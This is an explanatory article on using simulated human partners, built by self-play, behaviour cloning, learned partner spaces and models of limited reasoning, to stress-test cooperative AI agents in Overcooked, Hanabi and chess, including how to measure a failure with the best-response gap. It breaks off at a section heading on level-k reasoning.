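# Simulated Human Partners for Stress-Testing Cooperative AI

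## Simulated partners and what counts as exposing a failure

A simulated human partner is a program that stands in for a person when developers test an AI system designed to work with people. The AI system might assist a surgeon, help direct air traffic or share a kitchen in a video game. Most of the research uses games, which are cheap to run and produce a score. Testing with people is slow and expensive, but a program can play the same game thousands of times without tiring or improving with practice.

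Deciding how the program should behave is harder. Many researchers use AI systems that learned by playing with copies of themselves. Others train a program to imitate recorded human play. A third option is to use mathematical models of limited reasoning from economics and psychology. In level-k models, people think only a few steps ahead, and in quantal response models, they choose better options more often but not always. The argument for using these models is that a partner that errs the way people do should expose the failures that people would run into. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a failure, which is not the same as a low score.

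### Agents, partners and policies

The *agent* is the system under test, and its *partner* is the person or program acting alongside it. Each follows a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner, so it can change when the partner does. For example, if the partner is a cook who fetches onions but never plates, the best response includes fetching plates.

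*Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself as partners. It has been very successful in competitive games such as Go and StarCraft, but in cooperative games, agents trained this way often coordinate badly with new partners (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). This is because the copies develop conventions that newcomers don't share. For example, two copies that always pass each other on the left never collide, so training never corrects the habit, and they collide with a newcomer who passes on the right. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to copy the actions in recordings of human play. Researchers often use the resulting model as a *human proxy*, a simulated partner that replaces people in an evaluation.

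*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. Researchers usually measure it by *cross-play*, in which they score the agent with partners it never trained with. Those partners are normally other AI systems, and whether good cross-play scores predict good teamwork with people is less settled than the method's wide use suggests. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, describe a trial with human players that they designed to test this. Some evaluations combine several kinds of partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, covers tests with unfamiliar AI partners, learned human proxies and 40 real people.

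### The Overcooked kitchen

Many of these studies use a simplified two-player version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about cooks in a kitchen. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) describe the rules in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. The team earns 20 points for each soup served and none for anything else.

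The kitchen layout determines how much the players need each other. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen. One player has the onions and plates, the other has the pots and the serving counter, and neither can make a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped corridor around a long central counter. Either player can make and serve soup alone there, but the aisles are narrow, and a pair can save a lot of walking by passing onions across the counter.

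Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. They added to training the kinds of situation that an unknown partner might create, and found that failures with new partners came largely from agents never having met such situations, and much less from any subtle problem of coordination. If unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures, any partner that creates a wide enough range of situations may expose them, and a careful model of human reasoning adds less. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) lists the changes in Gessler and colleagues' replacement game: each player sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe varies at random, and the players can communicate, in one version by pressing a button that reveals the recipe.

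### Measuring a failure

A low score may only mean that the partner is weak and that nobody could have done better. The remedy is to compare the agent's score with the best score possible with the same partner:

best-response gap = score of the best response with partner P − score of the tested agent with partner P

Suppose an agent averages 60 points with one partner, where the best response would average 65. The gap is 5 points, or a quarter of a soup per game. With another partner, the agent averages 150 points where 200 are possible, so the gap is 50 points, or two and a half soups. The agent scores higher with the second partner but falls further short of what is possible, so a developer who looked only at raw scores would try to fix the wrong pairing.

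Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, call the same quantity "cooperative regret" and use it for training. A program searches for partners with which the agent has a large gap, and the agent then practises with them. They also point out that no agent may be able to bring the gap to zero with every partner. Suppose two players must each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they grab different ones. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, the agent must lose something with at least one of them. If it flips a coin, it fails half the time with both. In a longer game the agent can watch its partner and adjust, which shrinks the unavoidable part of the gap, but a gap above zero does not by itself prove that the agent is badly designed.

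The best response is also hard to find in a game as large as Overcooked, so researchers train a second agent with the partner and use its score as an estimate. If that agent scores below the true maximum, the measured gap is too small. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues raise the estimate whenever another policy they evaluate scores higher.

Evaluators still have to make two choices. The first is how large a gap counts as a failure. This is a judgement about the task, since a gap of half a soup matters far less than a gap of half a surgical operation. The second is how to combine the gaps across a *partner population*, a set of simulated partners with a weight on each. If 98 per cent of the weight is on the partner with a gap of 5 and 2 per cent is on the partner with a gap of 50, the average gap is 5.9, which barely reflects the serious failure.

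### The ZSC-Eval benchmark

In 2024 Wang, Zhang and colleagues included the comparison with a best response in *ZSC-Eval*, a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Instead of the gap, which is a difference, the benchmark uses a ratio called *best-response proximity*. This is the agent's score divided by the score of an approximate best response with the same partner, so the two pairings above get 60/65 = 0.92 and 150/200 = 0.75. The ratio puts strong and weak partners on one scale, but it makes losing 5 points out of 10 look worse than losing 50 out of 200.

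The benchmark also generates its own test partners. Each candidate trains on the ordinary game reward plus bonuses or penalties for a few kinds of event, such as picking up a plate or delivering a soup, while its teammate trains on the game reward alone. A candidate that receives a heavy penalty for every delivery has reason to leave deliveries to its teammate. The benchmark selects up to 30 partners from as many as 194 candidates, choosing those whose best responses differ most from one another. It uses best responses because two partners can look different yet call for the same behaviour from the agent, and so test the same skill twice.

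The benchmark produces a single score by dropping the top and bottom quarters of the results and averaging proximity over the rest. This makes the score stable but poor at detecting rare failures, because if an agent fails badly with three partners out of thirty, those three results are excluded.

Wang and colleagues then checked ZSC-Eval against people. They recruited 152 participants and kept valid data from 145. Each played 14 rounds of about a minute, with seven agents in two kitchens. The researchers compared how five of the training methods behind those agents ranked in play with people and in play with each of three kinds of simulated partner. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

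| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's own partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The result favours ZSC-Eval, but the evidence is rather thin. The comparison covers only five methods and two kitchens, and in one kitchen the human proxy did equally well. Plain self-play came last in every ranking, with people and with all three kinds of simulated partner, so part of the agreement was easy to get. The bigger limitation is that the check uses average scores. A developer can use it to predict which training method people will do better with, but not whether an agent that breaks down with one particular ZSC-Eval partner would break down with any person at all.

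### Hits, misses and false alarms

In stress-testing, a failure found with a simulated partner is in effect a prediction that the agent will fail in the same way with real people. The failure is a *hit* if the agent later loses points in that way with real people, and a *false alarm* if it never does. A *miss* is a failure that occurs with real people but that no simulated partner brought out. These definitions give two rates for comparing partner populations: the share of their reported failures that are hits, and the share of all real failures that they find. Adding more partners tends to raise the second rate but usually lowers the first.

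A failure found with simulated partners is hard to confirm with people, because nobody can train a best response to a live person. The self-play agents in ZSC-Eval trained for ten million time steps. At the 400 steps a minute used in its human trial, a volunteer would have to play for 17 days without a break to match that, and would get better along the way. The practical substitute is to have the same people play with several agents and measure how far the tested agent falls behind the best of them. This method will tend to understate the gap, because the best of a few agents is rarely the best possible.

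### The sabotage problem

A search for failures can easily produce false alarms if the partner is an adversary, trained to earn reward whenever the agent does badly. Adversaries work well in competitive games. But in Overcooked, as Knott and colleagues pointed out, such a partner could stand at the delivery counter and guarantee that the team earns nothing. Even a perfect agent would score zero, so the score is not evidence of a flaw in the agent.

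The best-response gap rules out a partner that blocks the counter all game, because even the best response scores zero with it and the gap is zero. It doesn't rule out a partner that cooperates as long as its teammate does exactly what its best response would do, then obstructs from the first deviation onwards. The gap is huge in this case because the best response gets the full score and almost every other teammate gets nothing. In *ROTATE*, Wang and colleagues produced this behaviour in a small game with an explicit "sabotage" move. Partners trained only to maximise the gap from the start of the game chose sabotage with probability close to 1 in over a third of the game's 341 non-terminal states. When the researchers also rewarded partners for staying competent in the states that the agent reached, sabotage nearly disappeared.

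A partner's behaviour alone does not always show which kind of partner it is. The same paper describes a robot chef in a corridor kitchen that makes a safety stop lasting the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. A designer worried about injuries might have wanted this, but an adversary might also have learned it to ruin the agent's score.

Test partners must be plausible, and researchers have tried several ways to make them so. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) require that a test partner be a best response to at least one possible teammate, which rules out partners that obstruct for the sake of it. In a small Overcooked kitchen, partners from two earlier methods blocked the plate dispenser so that the other player could not finish a dish. Under the new rule, the search instead found a partner that moved around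 the kitchen counterclockwise. A self-play agent that scored 240 points with its own copy scored 4.6 with this partner, because its policy worked only when both players went clockwise, and neither gave way when they met. A competent cook could move counterclockwise, so the low score points to a weakness in the agent.

Whether it is a hit depends on how many people walk counterclockwise, which no simulation can settle. The rule also fits people poorly. It admits partners that respond perfectly to a teammate unlike any person, but excludes a cook who forgets the soup or pauses to think, because these are rarely best responses to any teammate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) restricts the search differently, by letting the adversary choose only among partners that a fixed generative model of cooperative play can produce. ZSC-Eval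 keeps the game reward in every partner's training for the same purpose. Models of limited human reasoning would also restrict the search, with the advantage that experiments with people would set the limits.

### Why trials with people miss rare cases

Testing only with people would avoid such false alarms, but it can miss real failures. Suppose an agent fails with one type of user, and a share p of all users are of that type. The probability that n randomly chosen testers include nobody of that type is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the type makes up 2 per cent of users, this probability is 0.98²⁰ = 0.67 with 20 testers and still 0.13 with 100.

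Published trials are mostly in this range. The state-blocking study, with 40 participants, would miss such a type with probability 0.45, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), with 66, would miss it with probability 0.26. With ZSC-Eval's 145 participants, the probability falls to 0.05, so a team needs about that many for a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one such user. Even then, a single bad game among 145 players looks like noise. Knott and colleagues found in preliminary trials that the noise and variety of human play hid almost everything unless the sample was huge, so they turned to hand-written tests. A product with 100,000 users would have 2,000 of this type.

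The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that testers are a random sample of eventual users. ZSC-Eval's participants came from a university platform and were aged 18 to 35. If a habit is common only among older people, recruiting more students will not reveal it.

### High scores without cooperation

Researchers who run trials with people can also miss a failure that occurs during the trial if they record only the score. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, counted how often teammates used each other's work. They looked for pairs of actions in which one player makes the other's later action possible, such as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call such a pair a constructive interdependence, and count it only if the object ends up serving the team's goal and does not merely go back and forth. They tested four trained agents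 with 31 people in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens.

Score and cooperation were strongly correlated (0.81) in Forced Coordination, where nobody can cook alone, but only weakly (0.19) in Counter Circuit. The agent with the highest average score in Counter Circuit earned 76 points with people but had fewer than two constructive interdependencies per game. The human players did try to cooperate, but the agents left unused between 70 and 98 per cent of the openings people gave them in Counter Circuit, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. The count includes any object put down where the other player could use it, so some of those openings may not have been offers, but the difference between the two kitchens is large.

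In the same study, the researchers also paired the agents with a simple scripted partner that passed onions across the counter in Counter Circuit. The agents left 76 to 100 per cent of its openings unused, and two of the four scored nothing with it. This is close to a successful test, since the script revealed a weakness that recurred with people. Learned human proxies overstated how well the agents would do with people. The four agents earned 100 to 160 points with the proxies in that kitchen, but 23 to 76 with real players.

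An unhelpful agent can still earn a high reward because a person will often make up for it by doing more of the work. The best-response gap shows this failure whenever cooperation would have earned more points. If working alone earns just as many, an agent that ignores its partner loses no points, so even if it frustrates its partner, it has not failed in the sense used here.

### The claim in four premises

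Reasoning-based partners are built from experimentally tested models of limited human reasoning. The argument for using them is that they expose more of an agent's real failures than partners made by self-play or behaviour cloning, with a tolerable number of false alarms. That follows only if four things are true.

1. *Fit.* The models predict what people do in the experiments that test them. Otherwise the partners' mistakes are as arbitrary as any other program's, and there is no reason to expect hits from them.
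2. *Coverage.* A population of such partners contains the differences between people, rare types included. A model that describes the average player very well could still miss the 2 per cent.
3. *Transfer.* The models stay accurate away from the games and groups of people that supplied their data. A rule fitted to single choices in a laboratory has to say something useful about a cook who makes hundreds of moves, next to a machine.
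4. *Real failures that other partners miss.* The failures that the partners expose recur with people, and cheaper partners would not have exposed them. Even a perfect model of human play would be redundant if a clumsy script or a random wanderer turned up the same faults, and after the findings of Gessler and colleagues about unfamiliar situations, that is a live possibility in the original Overcooked.

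## Partners from self-play and from recorded human play

Partners built from self-play or from recordings of people need less compute than reasoning-based partners, so they are the baseline that reasoning-based partners have to beat. Both types of baseline partner have improved a lot since 2019. Most of the evidence about them is indirect, because researchers have mainly used them to train agents and then measured how well the agents did with people. This evidence is still relevant to testing, because if practice with a set of partners makes an agent better with people, those partners probably put it in situations that it handled badly and that people also create.

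### How self-play settles on a private convention

A small calculation shows how a habit such as always passing on the left takes hold. Two players meet in a corridor, and each steps to the left or to the right. They pass if both choose left or both choose right, which earns 1 point. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. In self-play the same policy controls both players. If it steps left with probability p, the expected score is

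p² + (1 − p)²

The slope of this expression is 4p − 2, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. Training moves p in whichever direction raises the score. An agent that starts at 0.51 therefore ends up always stepping left, and one that starts at 0.49 ends up always stepping right.

Longer games have many such choices, and an agent that never encounters the other convention in training has no reason to learn to wait or give way.

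*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* shows this kind of split in Overcooked. The researchers compared separately trained self-play agents in the same corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, each holding an onion. Some preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise. Training in many different kitchens had not removed these conventions. In a simpler game from the same study, two players had to meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many arrangements of the goals handled new arrangements well but did worse when the partner was also new.

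*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to explain why self-play works so well in Go. Overestimating an opponent does little harm, but overestimating a partner can lose nearly all of the reward. In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent picks the option that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner goes for an outcome worth 8, and they both get 1 if the partner blunders.

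### How a clone learns and drifts

Behaviour cloning treats play as a labelling exercise. Each recorded moment supplies a situation s and the action a that the person took. The model gives a probability to every possible action, and training minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice in the i-th of N moments. The loss is zero if the model gave every recorded action a probability of 1. The game's reward appears nowhere in the formula, so the clone learns what people do but not what they are trying to achieve.

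A clone trained on recorded human play can drift away from those recordings during a game. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of making a move that no recorded player would have made. Its chance of getting through a 400-step game without such a move is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. After the first stray move, it may be in a situation that the recordings don't contain. Its predictions there are close to guesses, which makes another stray move more likely. In a cooking game, a person who drops an onion in the wrong place still wants to deliver soup and can work out how to recover. Testing the clone with a machine partner adds to the drift, because the recordings usually show people playing with people, and the machine can create situations that didn't arise in those games.

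A clone can also make mistakes by averaging the behavior of different players. If half of the recorded players went clockwise from some spot and half went counterclockwise, a clone without memory gets the lowest loss by giving each direction a probability of one half. It may then turn back and forth, which none of the recorded players did, unless its input shows which way it was already heading.

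### The early trials with people

Carroll and colleagues ran the first large comparison in Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and kept about 16 games for each kitchen, discarding those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. They randomly split each kitchen's games into two sets and trained a clone on each set. One clone served as a practice partner for a new agent, and the other served as the human proxy in the evaluation. Both clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into another player, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

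When paired with the proxy, the agent that had practised with a clone did far better than agents from self-play. It also beat agents from population-based training, in which a group of agents learn by playing with each other. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

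The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved, but the proxy couldn't. The habit was a real fault that would cause problems for any new partner, but testing with a partner that never learns overstates the harm it does.

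The trial did not establish why the clone had helped. The clone played more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by exposing the new agent to more situations, whether or not they were human-like. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should then have produced more robust agents too, and it had not. Gessler and colleagues later found that unfamiliar situations cause most failures with new partners, which makes the explanation seem more plausible than it did in 2019.

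Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no recordings of human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting point. It keeps a snapshot of each agent before training, at half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then practises with all 96 snapshots. The snapshots no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

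The 32 separate runs supply different conventions. In the corridor game, the chance that 32 independent agents all end up on the same side is less than one in two billion. The early snapshots supply weak players, and these mattered most. The new agent and a human proxy together delivered 10.6 soups per game when the agent had practised with all the snapshots, but 4.7 when it had practised with only the finished agents. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

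In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other kind of agent, including clone-trained agents (p < 0.001), and people preferred it as a partner. Fictitious Co-Play's training partners, which were made without human data, had therefore provided better practice than clones of human players. Clone-trained agents again beat agents trained by plain self-play.

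The comparison was uneven, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games for each kitchen and divided them between two clones, one for practice and one for evaluation. The clone-trained agent therefore practised with a single clone made from half of a small data set, while the other agent practised with 96 snapshots.

The players' behaviour gives a better idea of what the snapshots added. People stood still for much of the game, which is rare in fully trained self-play agents but common in half-trained ones. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one. Carroll and colleagues had already seen such a preference do harm when their self-play agent waited for a person to deliver soup from the top pot while that person was busy filling the bottom one. Any simulated partner that used both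 pots could have exposed this problem.

### From a list of partners to a space of partners

A population of 96 is still a list, and a task with many strategies might need a very long one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaced the list with a continuous space. Their method is called GAMMA, and it uses a variational autoencoder, a model with two halves. The encoder reads a recorded game and compresses the player's style into a short string of numbers, z. The decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

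E[Σ log π(aₜ | z, game so far)] − β · KL(q(z | whole game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the recorded actions well. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output distribution, q, gets further from a standard bell curve. KL measures that distance, and β scales the penalty. The penalty keeps the styles clustered around a common centre, so a z drawn at random from the bell curve will usually decode into a sensible player. The design also helps with the averaging problem, because clockwise and counterclockwise players can have different values of z.

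The recorded games can come from people, self-play agents or both. If human games are scarce, the researchers train the model mostly on self-play games and then fine-tune it on the human ones. They also average the z values of the human games and sample new practice partners from around that average.

Their trial tested nine kinds of agent with 80 participants in Counter Circuit and a harder version of that kitchen, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with a self-play population scored 64 with people, while one trained with a GAMMA space built from the same population scored 88. The best agent in both kitchens was built using both artificial and human games. It beat the strongest older method by 60 per cent in Counter Circuit and 43 per cent in the harder kitchen.

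The trial also reversed the 2021 result. In the harder kitchen, plain practice with a clone worked best among the older methods, probably because a self-play population can miss more strategies when the game has more of them. One population in the study had no partners that used tomatoes. CoMeDi, the method that generated it, looks for partners with different conventions but avoids pairings that ruin the game. An onion cook and a tomato cook can fill a pot with a mixture that neither can use, so CoMeDi did not put both in one population. The GAMMA space built from those partners also had no tomato cooks, and agents trained with the population or the space did poorly with people. A learned space can blend the styles in its data, but it is unlikely to produce a strategy that no player in the data used.

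### Searching the space for failures

GAMMA draws its partners at random, which is a slow way to find the ones that cause trouble. GOAT, the method in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, searches for them. It starts with a random z, which a second network, the adversary, changes into a new value. The decoder turns that value into a partner P, who plays one game with its own copy and another with the agent C. The adversary's reward is

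regret = V(P, P) − V(P, C)

where V is the score of a pair. The adversary therefore looks for partners that do well with themselves but badly with the agent, while the agent practises with whatever the adversary finds. The decoder stays frozen throughout. The adversary can choose a partner but cannot teach it anything, so no partner can learn to sabotage the agent. This protection is only as good as the games that trained the decoder, since a saboteur in the data could reappear in the space.

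Both terms of the regret formula are necessary. When the researchers rewarded the adversary only for low scores, it kept choosing useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The regret formula gives no reward for choosing such a partner, because it also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself.

In a trial with 40 people, the GOAT agent scored 38 per cent higher than the GAMMA agent in the harder kitchen, but their scores did not differ significantly in Counter Circuit.

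GOAT is the closest of these methods to a stress test because its search keeps finding partners with whom the agent does badly. But V(P, P) is a poor substitute for the score of a best response. For example, two cooks who fetch onions but never touch a plate will never serve a soup, so V(P, P) is zero and the regret cannot be positive. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing such a partner, even if the agent fails badly with it and a better agent would do well. Many real people specialise in this way. The space of partners was learned from games between artificial agents, with no human data. The human trial tested the finished agent, so it does not show how many of the partners found during the search resembled real people.

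### Clones with practice: the Hanabi proxies

Recordings of human play have also become more useful, mainly because of much larger data sets and a fix for drift. The best example is Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets zero. Self-play can produce very odd conventions in this game. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play.

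Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players share a set of conventions. They first trained two ordinary clones for the two-player game and two for the three-player game. Even with this much data, the clones were fragile. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the three-player clones did so in 76 and 66 per cent.

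The researchers then let each clone practise by self-play, with a penalty for departing from its original style:

loss = (1 − λ) · (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ · KL(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

The first part falls as the proxy's score improves, and the second grows as the proxy's action probabilities move away from the clone's. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the proxy can develop private conventions, to 1, where it stays a clone. With a suitable value in between, the share of games scoring zero fell below 0.4 per cent, and the average score rose to about 23 with two players and 21 with three.

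Did the proxies still play like people? Dizdarević and colleagues ran three checks.

- The proxies coordinated well with the original clones, except in games where a clone collapsed. This is weak evidence, because each proxy started as a copy of a clone and paid a penalty for changing.
- On human games held back from training, the two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the person's actual move 63 per cent of the time, which was 3 and 8 percentage points less often than their clones. The three-player proxies managed 43 and 44 per cent.
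- Two broad habits matched the recordings closely. When a hint was available, for example, people in two-player games gave one 47 per cent of the time and the proxies 45 and 48 per cent.

The second check is the most informative, and it suggests that adding skill modestly reduced human likeness. None of the checks involved a live person. The researchers call direct play with people the ultimate validation and leave it to future work.

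The proxies are kept on a private server so that developers can't train against them, and only 3,079 human games have been released. The first results are from 2025.

| Agent | Average score, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.0 | not tested |
| Agent trained with a clone | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play, no human data | 13.9 | 12.9 |
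| Proxy method with the released games only | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Plain self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Fictitious Co-Play came well behind clone training in the two-player game, the reverse of its result in Overcooked. The clone-trained agent may have had an advantage because the judges also began as clones, but off-belief learning still came first. This method prevents private conventions by training the agent to read its partner's past moves as if a simpler player had made them. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

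The averages also don't show how the agents failed. Other-Play, which stops an agent from relying on arbitrary choices such as one colour over another, had a two-player average of 13.9 but a median of 19, so the worse half of its games must have averaged less than 9. It coordinated well in many games but failed in others, and a developer would want to know which kind of play caused the failures.

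### Strong chess engines with weaker teammates

Chess has even more recorded play than Hanabi, sorted by player strength. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used this to test whether a strong engine makes a good teammate. In one of its games, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member of a team plays it. In the other, one member names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. The weak members were clones from Maia, a family of neural networks trained on a great deal of recorded play to predict the moves of online players at particular ratings.

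An AlphaZero-type chess engine trained by self-play was an inadequate partner for weaker players. It chooses moves as if it will also play the follow-up, which a weaker teammate may not find. The researchers built agents that allowed for the teammate's likely errors. These agents beat the self-play engine in team games, although they were worse at ordinary chess. More self-play would not have exposed the engine's flaw, because its partners would have been equally strong copies of itself.

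### Whether simulated rankings hold with people

Two studies from 2026 each tested their agents with both simulated partners and people, so they show whether the simulated results were a good guide to the results with people. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* uses a burrito-kitchen game in which each player sees only the nearby area. Its new agent, PIP, keeps an estimate of where its partner is and what the partner is likely to do next. The researchers tested PIP, GAMMA and GOAT agents with 12 simulated partners chosen by the ZSC-Eval method, and then with 66 people, who each played one two-minute game with every agent. Only the order of the scores can be compared between the first two columns of figures.

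| Agent | Score with simulated partners (open layout) | Score with people | Overall rating by people (1 to 7) | People who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 163 | 356 | 3.45 | 10 |
| GOAT | 166 | 370 | 3.18 | 8 |
| PIP | 249 | 476 | 5.27 | 48 |

PIP scored highest in every comparison, both with people and in simulation. Its 34 per cent lead over GAMMA with people was within the range of its leads in simulation, which ran from 28 to 159 per cent depending on the layout. The order of GOAT and GAMMA was much less certain. With people, GOAT scored slightly higher, but by less than the margin of error. In simulation, it was ahead in three burrito layouts but behind in the fourth, in an Overcooked kitchen and in a mining game. People rated GOAT below GAMMA in all six survey categories, despite its slightly higher score. Simulated partners produce only the score, so testing with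 them could not have predicted these ratings.

In the second study, on partner and environment diversity, an agent called CECP practises with a population of self-play agents in thousands of randomly generated kitchens and also learns to predict what will happen next. Each of the 73 participants played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. CECP had the highest average score with unfamiliar AI partners, human proxies and people. With people, it scored highest in both kitchens.

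The researchers trained the proxies in this study on the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019, using only the games held back for evaluation. That left five games per kitchen, and three for Forced Coordination. The proxies were crude, but testing with them still identified the right winner.

CECP beat the agent trained with CoMeDi's population, even though CECP's practice partners were less varied. On a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same situation, where zero means that all of them act alike, CECP's population scored 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and CoMeDi's 0.43. CECP had also practised in far more kitchens, so its win doesn't show how much variety in partners helps, but it is evidence against judging a population by this score alone.

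In both studies, simulated partners identified a clear winner, as clones had in 2019 and 2021, but they have been much less reliable about the rest of the ranking. In the earlier ZSC-Eval trial, agents' ranking with self-play partners in one kitchen had almost no relation to their ranking with people. Scores with the proxies in the study by Biswas and colleagues also greatly overstated how well agents would do with people. Liang and colleagues add that an agent trained with a clone can exploit the quirks of a similar clone in the evaluation, so they tested such agents only with people. None of these trials tracked whether a particular failure with a simulated partner recurred with a person.

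### What each kind of partner can expose

Self-play populations are good at exposing an agent that depends on one convention, because a partner from another training run will often follow a different one. They need no human data. Including early snapshots also tests whether the agent can cope with incompetent partners. But these populations contain few partners with consistent bad habits, such as a person who always waits beside the pot until the soup is ready because leaving feels risky. Training tends to remove habits that lower the score, and an untrained partner's errors follow no pattern. The populations also can't be used to estimate how common a failure will be with people, because the share of snapshots that go clockwise is unrelated to the share of people who do.

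Clones can capture habits like waiting by the pot, and with enough data they could show how common each habit is, but the Overcooked data sets are tiny. Sixteen games involve at most 32 people, and a type that makes up 2 per cent of users has a 52 per cent chance of being absent from a random group of that size. Removing the lowest-scoring games, as Carroll and colleagues did, makes it even harder to include the people with whom an agent is most likely to fail. The Hanabi data are large enough to contain rare types, but only among players who have learnt the website's conventions. In the released two-player games the average score is 23.4 and the lowest is 13, so complete beginners are probably missing. Training the proxies further through self-play then pushes them closer to competent play.

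Learned partner spaces such as GAMMA's inherit these limits from the games they were trained on. They are most useful for generating combinations, such as a recorded style at a skill level that nobody recorded, though real people may not play that way.

The proxies from Dizdarević and colleagues also don't learn from one game to the next. They take account of their partner's earlier moves within a game, but start the next game unchanged. People carry over what they have learnt, so they may find a way around an agent's fault, as they did in 2019, or come to trust the agent too much. A test made of separate games with fixed partners will not show either.

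Clones also need recordings of people doing the task. A developer with a new product has no recordings until people have used it, so the developer finds out late if it fails with some of them. Self-play is available from the start but contains no information about people. A model that predicts a person's choice from the possible actions and their rewards could in principle fill this gap, if its predictions are accurate enough.

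## Models of limited strategic reasoning

Without recorded play, the standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. A researcher can work one out from the rules and rewards alone, but it describes players who reason perfectly and predict each other's plans correctly. Behavioural game theory, which tests such predictions in experiments, uses the same inputs but allows for human limits. In its models, players may think only a step or two about what others will do, choose a worse option by mistake, or care about more than their own reward.

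These departures can all lead to the same choice. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the centipede game, in which two players take turns over a growing pot of money. The first player can take $4 and leave $1 for the other, or pass. The second can then take $8 and leave $2, or pass, and so on for a number of moves that both players know in advance. Whoever moves last should take, so the player before should take first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of first movers take the money in laboratory experiments. The rest may expect the second player to pass, may have made a mistake, or may like the fact that passing doubles the total. The reason matters to a teammate because a player who passed out of generosity will probably pass again.

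### The stag hunt

A simpler game shows how each kind of departure affects a cooperative agent. Two players each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. If both choose stag, each gets 10. A player who chooses stag alone gets 0, and a player who chooses hare always gets 7.

If the partner chooses stag with probability p, stag earns 10p on average and hare earns 7, so stag is the best response only when p is above 0.7. Both players choosing stag and both choosing hare are Nash equilibria. An agent that settled on stag in self-play scores 10 in every game with a copy of itself, and its training gives no evidence that stag earns less on average than hare with a partner who chooses stag less than 70 per cent of the time. To predict how the agent will do with people, a developer needs to estimate p.

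### Level-k and the number-guessing game

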